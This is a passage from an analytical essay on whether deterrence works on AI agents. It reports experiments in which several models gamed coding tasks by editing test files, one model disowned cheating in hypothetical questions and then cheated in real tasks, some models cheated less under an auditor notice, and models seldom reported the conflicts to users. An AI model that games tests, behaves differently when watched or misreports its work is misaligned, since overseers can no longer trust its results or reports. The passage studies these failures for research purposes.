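In half of the trials, the instructions included a notice that a human auditor would review every change to the files. They did not mention any punishment, so the notice raised only the apparent chance of detection.

| Model | Cheated without the notice | Cheated with the notice |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 75% |
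| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 67% | 63% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 68% | 70% |
| Kimi K3 (added later) | 95% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash (added later) | 100% | 100% |

Ozer and Nti registered their main analysis in advance, which guards against picking the most flattering result afterwards. Across the five original models, the notice reduced the odds of cheating by about 40%, but this was not statistically significant after a correction for testing several hypotheses (adjusted p = 0.093). The effect looks much stronger with Kimi and Gemini included, but the researchers added those two after completing the registered trials. The differences between individual models are also exploratory. Still, Kimi's fall from 57 cheating trials in 60 to 26 in 60 is unlikely to be chance.

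DeepSeek and Qwen took the notice into account. In the trials where they cheated, their written reasoning considered the risk of detection far more often with the notice than without it (53% of trials against 18% for DeepSeek, and 62% against 17% for Qwen). When the researchers had earlier asked about hypothetical shortcuts, these two models had also cited the risk of getting caught most often as a reason to refuse. But neither cheated noticeably less when that risk went up.

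GPT-5.6 rejected the shortcut in all 200 hypothetical cases but then cheated in 86% of the real tasks, so a model's answers about cheating are poor evidence of how it will act.

A short instruction worked far better than the auditor. The instruction was to follow the specification over any test that contradicted it, leave that test failing, and report the conflict. With this instruction, none of the seven models cheated in 280 trials. In comparable trials without it, the five models that cheated did so 88% of the time.

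This makes some of the original cheating look less serious, because the first instructions required two incompatible things without ranking them. The new instruction ranked them and also made reporting a conflict an acceptable outcome, which eased the pressure to pass every test.

Confusion does not explain all of the cheating, because Qwen and DeepSeek edited the test file in 27 trials even though the instructions plainly forbade it. The model's reasoning identified the conflict in 97% of all cheating trials, but only 30% of its reports to the user explained it clearly. Clear instructions also help only with conflicts that somebody has foreseen.

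### How this compares with deterring people

Becker's model of deterrence fits training better than it fits people. Managers respond to their estimate of the risk of getting caught. The training process responds to the actual scores, so a better monitor has an effect whether or not it is announced, and an announcement alone has none. A finished model is more like a manager, because it can act only on the information it has about the risk.

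For people, the likelihood of arrest deters more than the length of the sentence. Nobody has shown whether the same is true of AI systems. Wong and colleagues found that both heavier penalties and more sensitive monitors reduced hacking in training, but they did not compare rare, heavy penalties with frequent, light ones that had the same average penalty. The purchasing experiment raised the fine and the risk of an audit together. The auditor's notice changed only the risk of detection, and its mixed results suggest that this risk does not deter every model equally.

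Training has its clearest advantage in specific deterrence. Prison does little to stop people from reoffending, whereas a penalty in training can substantially change how a model later behaves, and the change carries over to every copy of that model. Once a model is finished, punishment can change its behaviour only through its memory or its instructions.

One experiment suggests that small models learn little from such lessons. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026), groups of four AI players received 20 tokens in each of ten rounds and could put any number into a shared pot. Each token in the pot returned 0.4 tokens to every player, so contributing one token left the group 0.6 tokens better off but the contributor 0.6 worse off. People usually contribute less as the rounds go by, but their contributions rise if they can pay to punish those who contribute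 little.

Teo describes punishment among the AI players as "inert". The players' contributions stayed flat or rose even without punishment, so there was no decline for punishment to prevent. Some players also punished those who had contributed. The players were all versions of Qwen 2.5, an older family of models, and the study is a working draft. Larger models that keep a record of past rounds might respond differently.

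General deterrence looks more promising, because Grok and Gemini reacted strongly to news that another company had been fined. But the researchers put that news directly into the agents' instructions. A company could do the same, although one that profits from the violations has little reason to.

None of the agents in these experiments could lose anything, because the fines would have fallen on an imaginary company and the agents, unlike an A-corp, owned no property that a court could take. The training experiments used fairly small models and loopholes the researchers already understood, so their detection rates are probably better than a developer could expect with a large model on unfamiliar tasks.

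The experiments also involved code, conversations, stories and toner rather than the official figures that schools, hospitals and companies report. A closer test would have AI agents record hospital waiting times or bill Medicare, and would vary the audit rate and the penalty separately. Researchers could then compare each agent's figures with the true ones, including in cases no auditor had checked.
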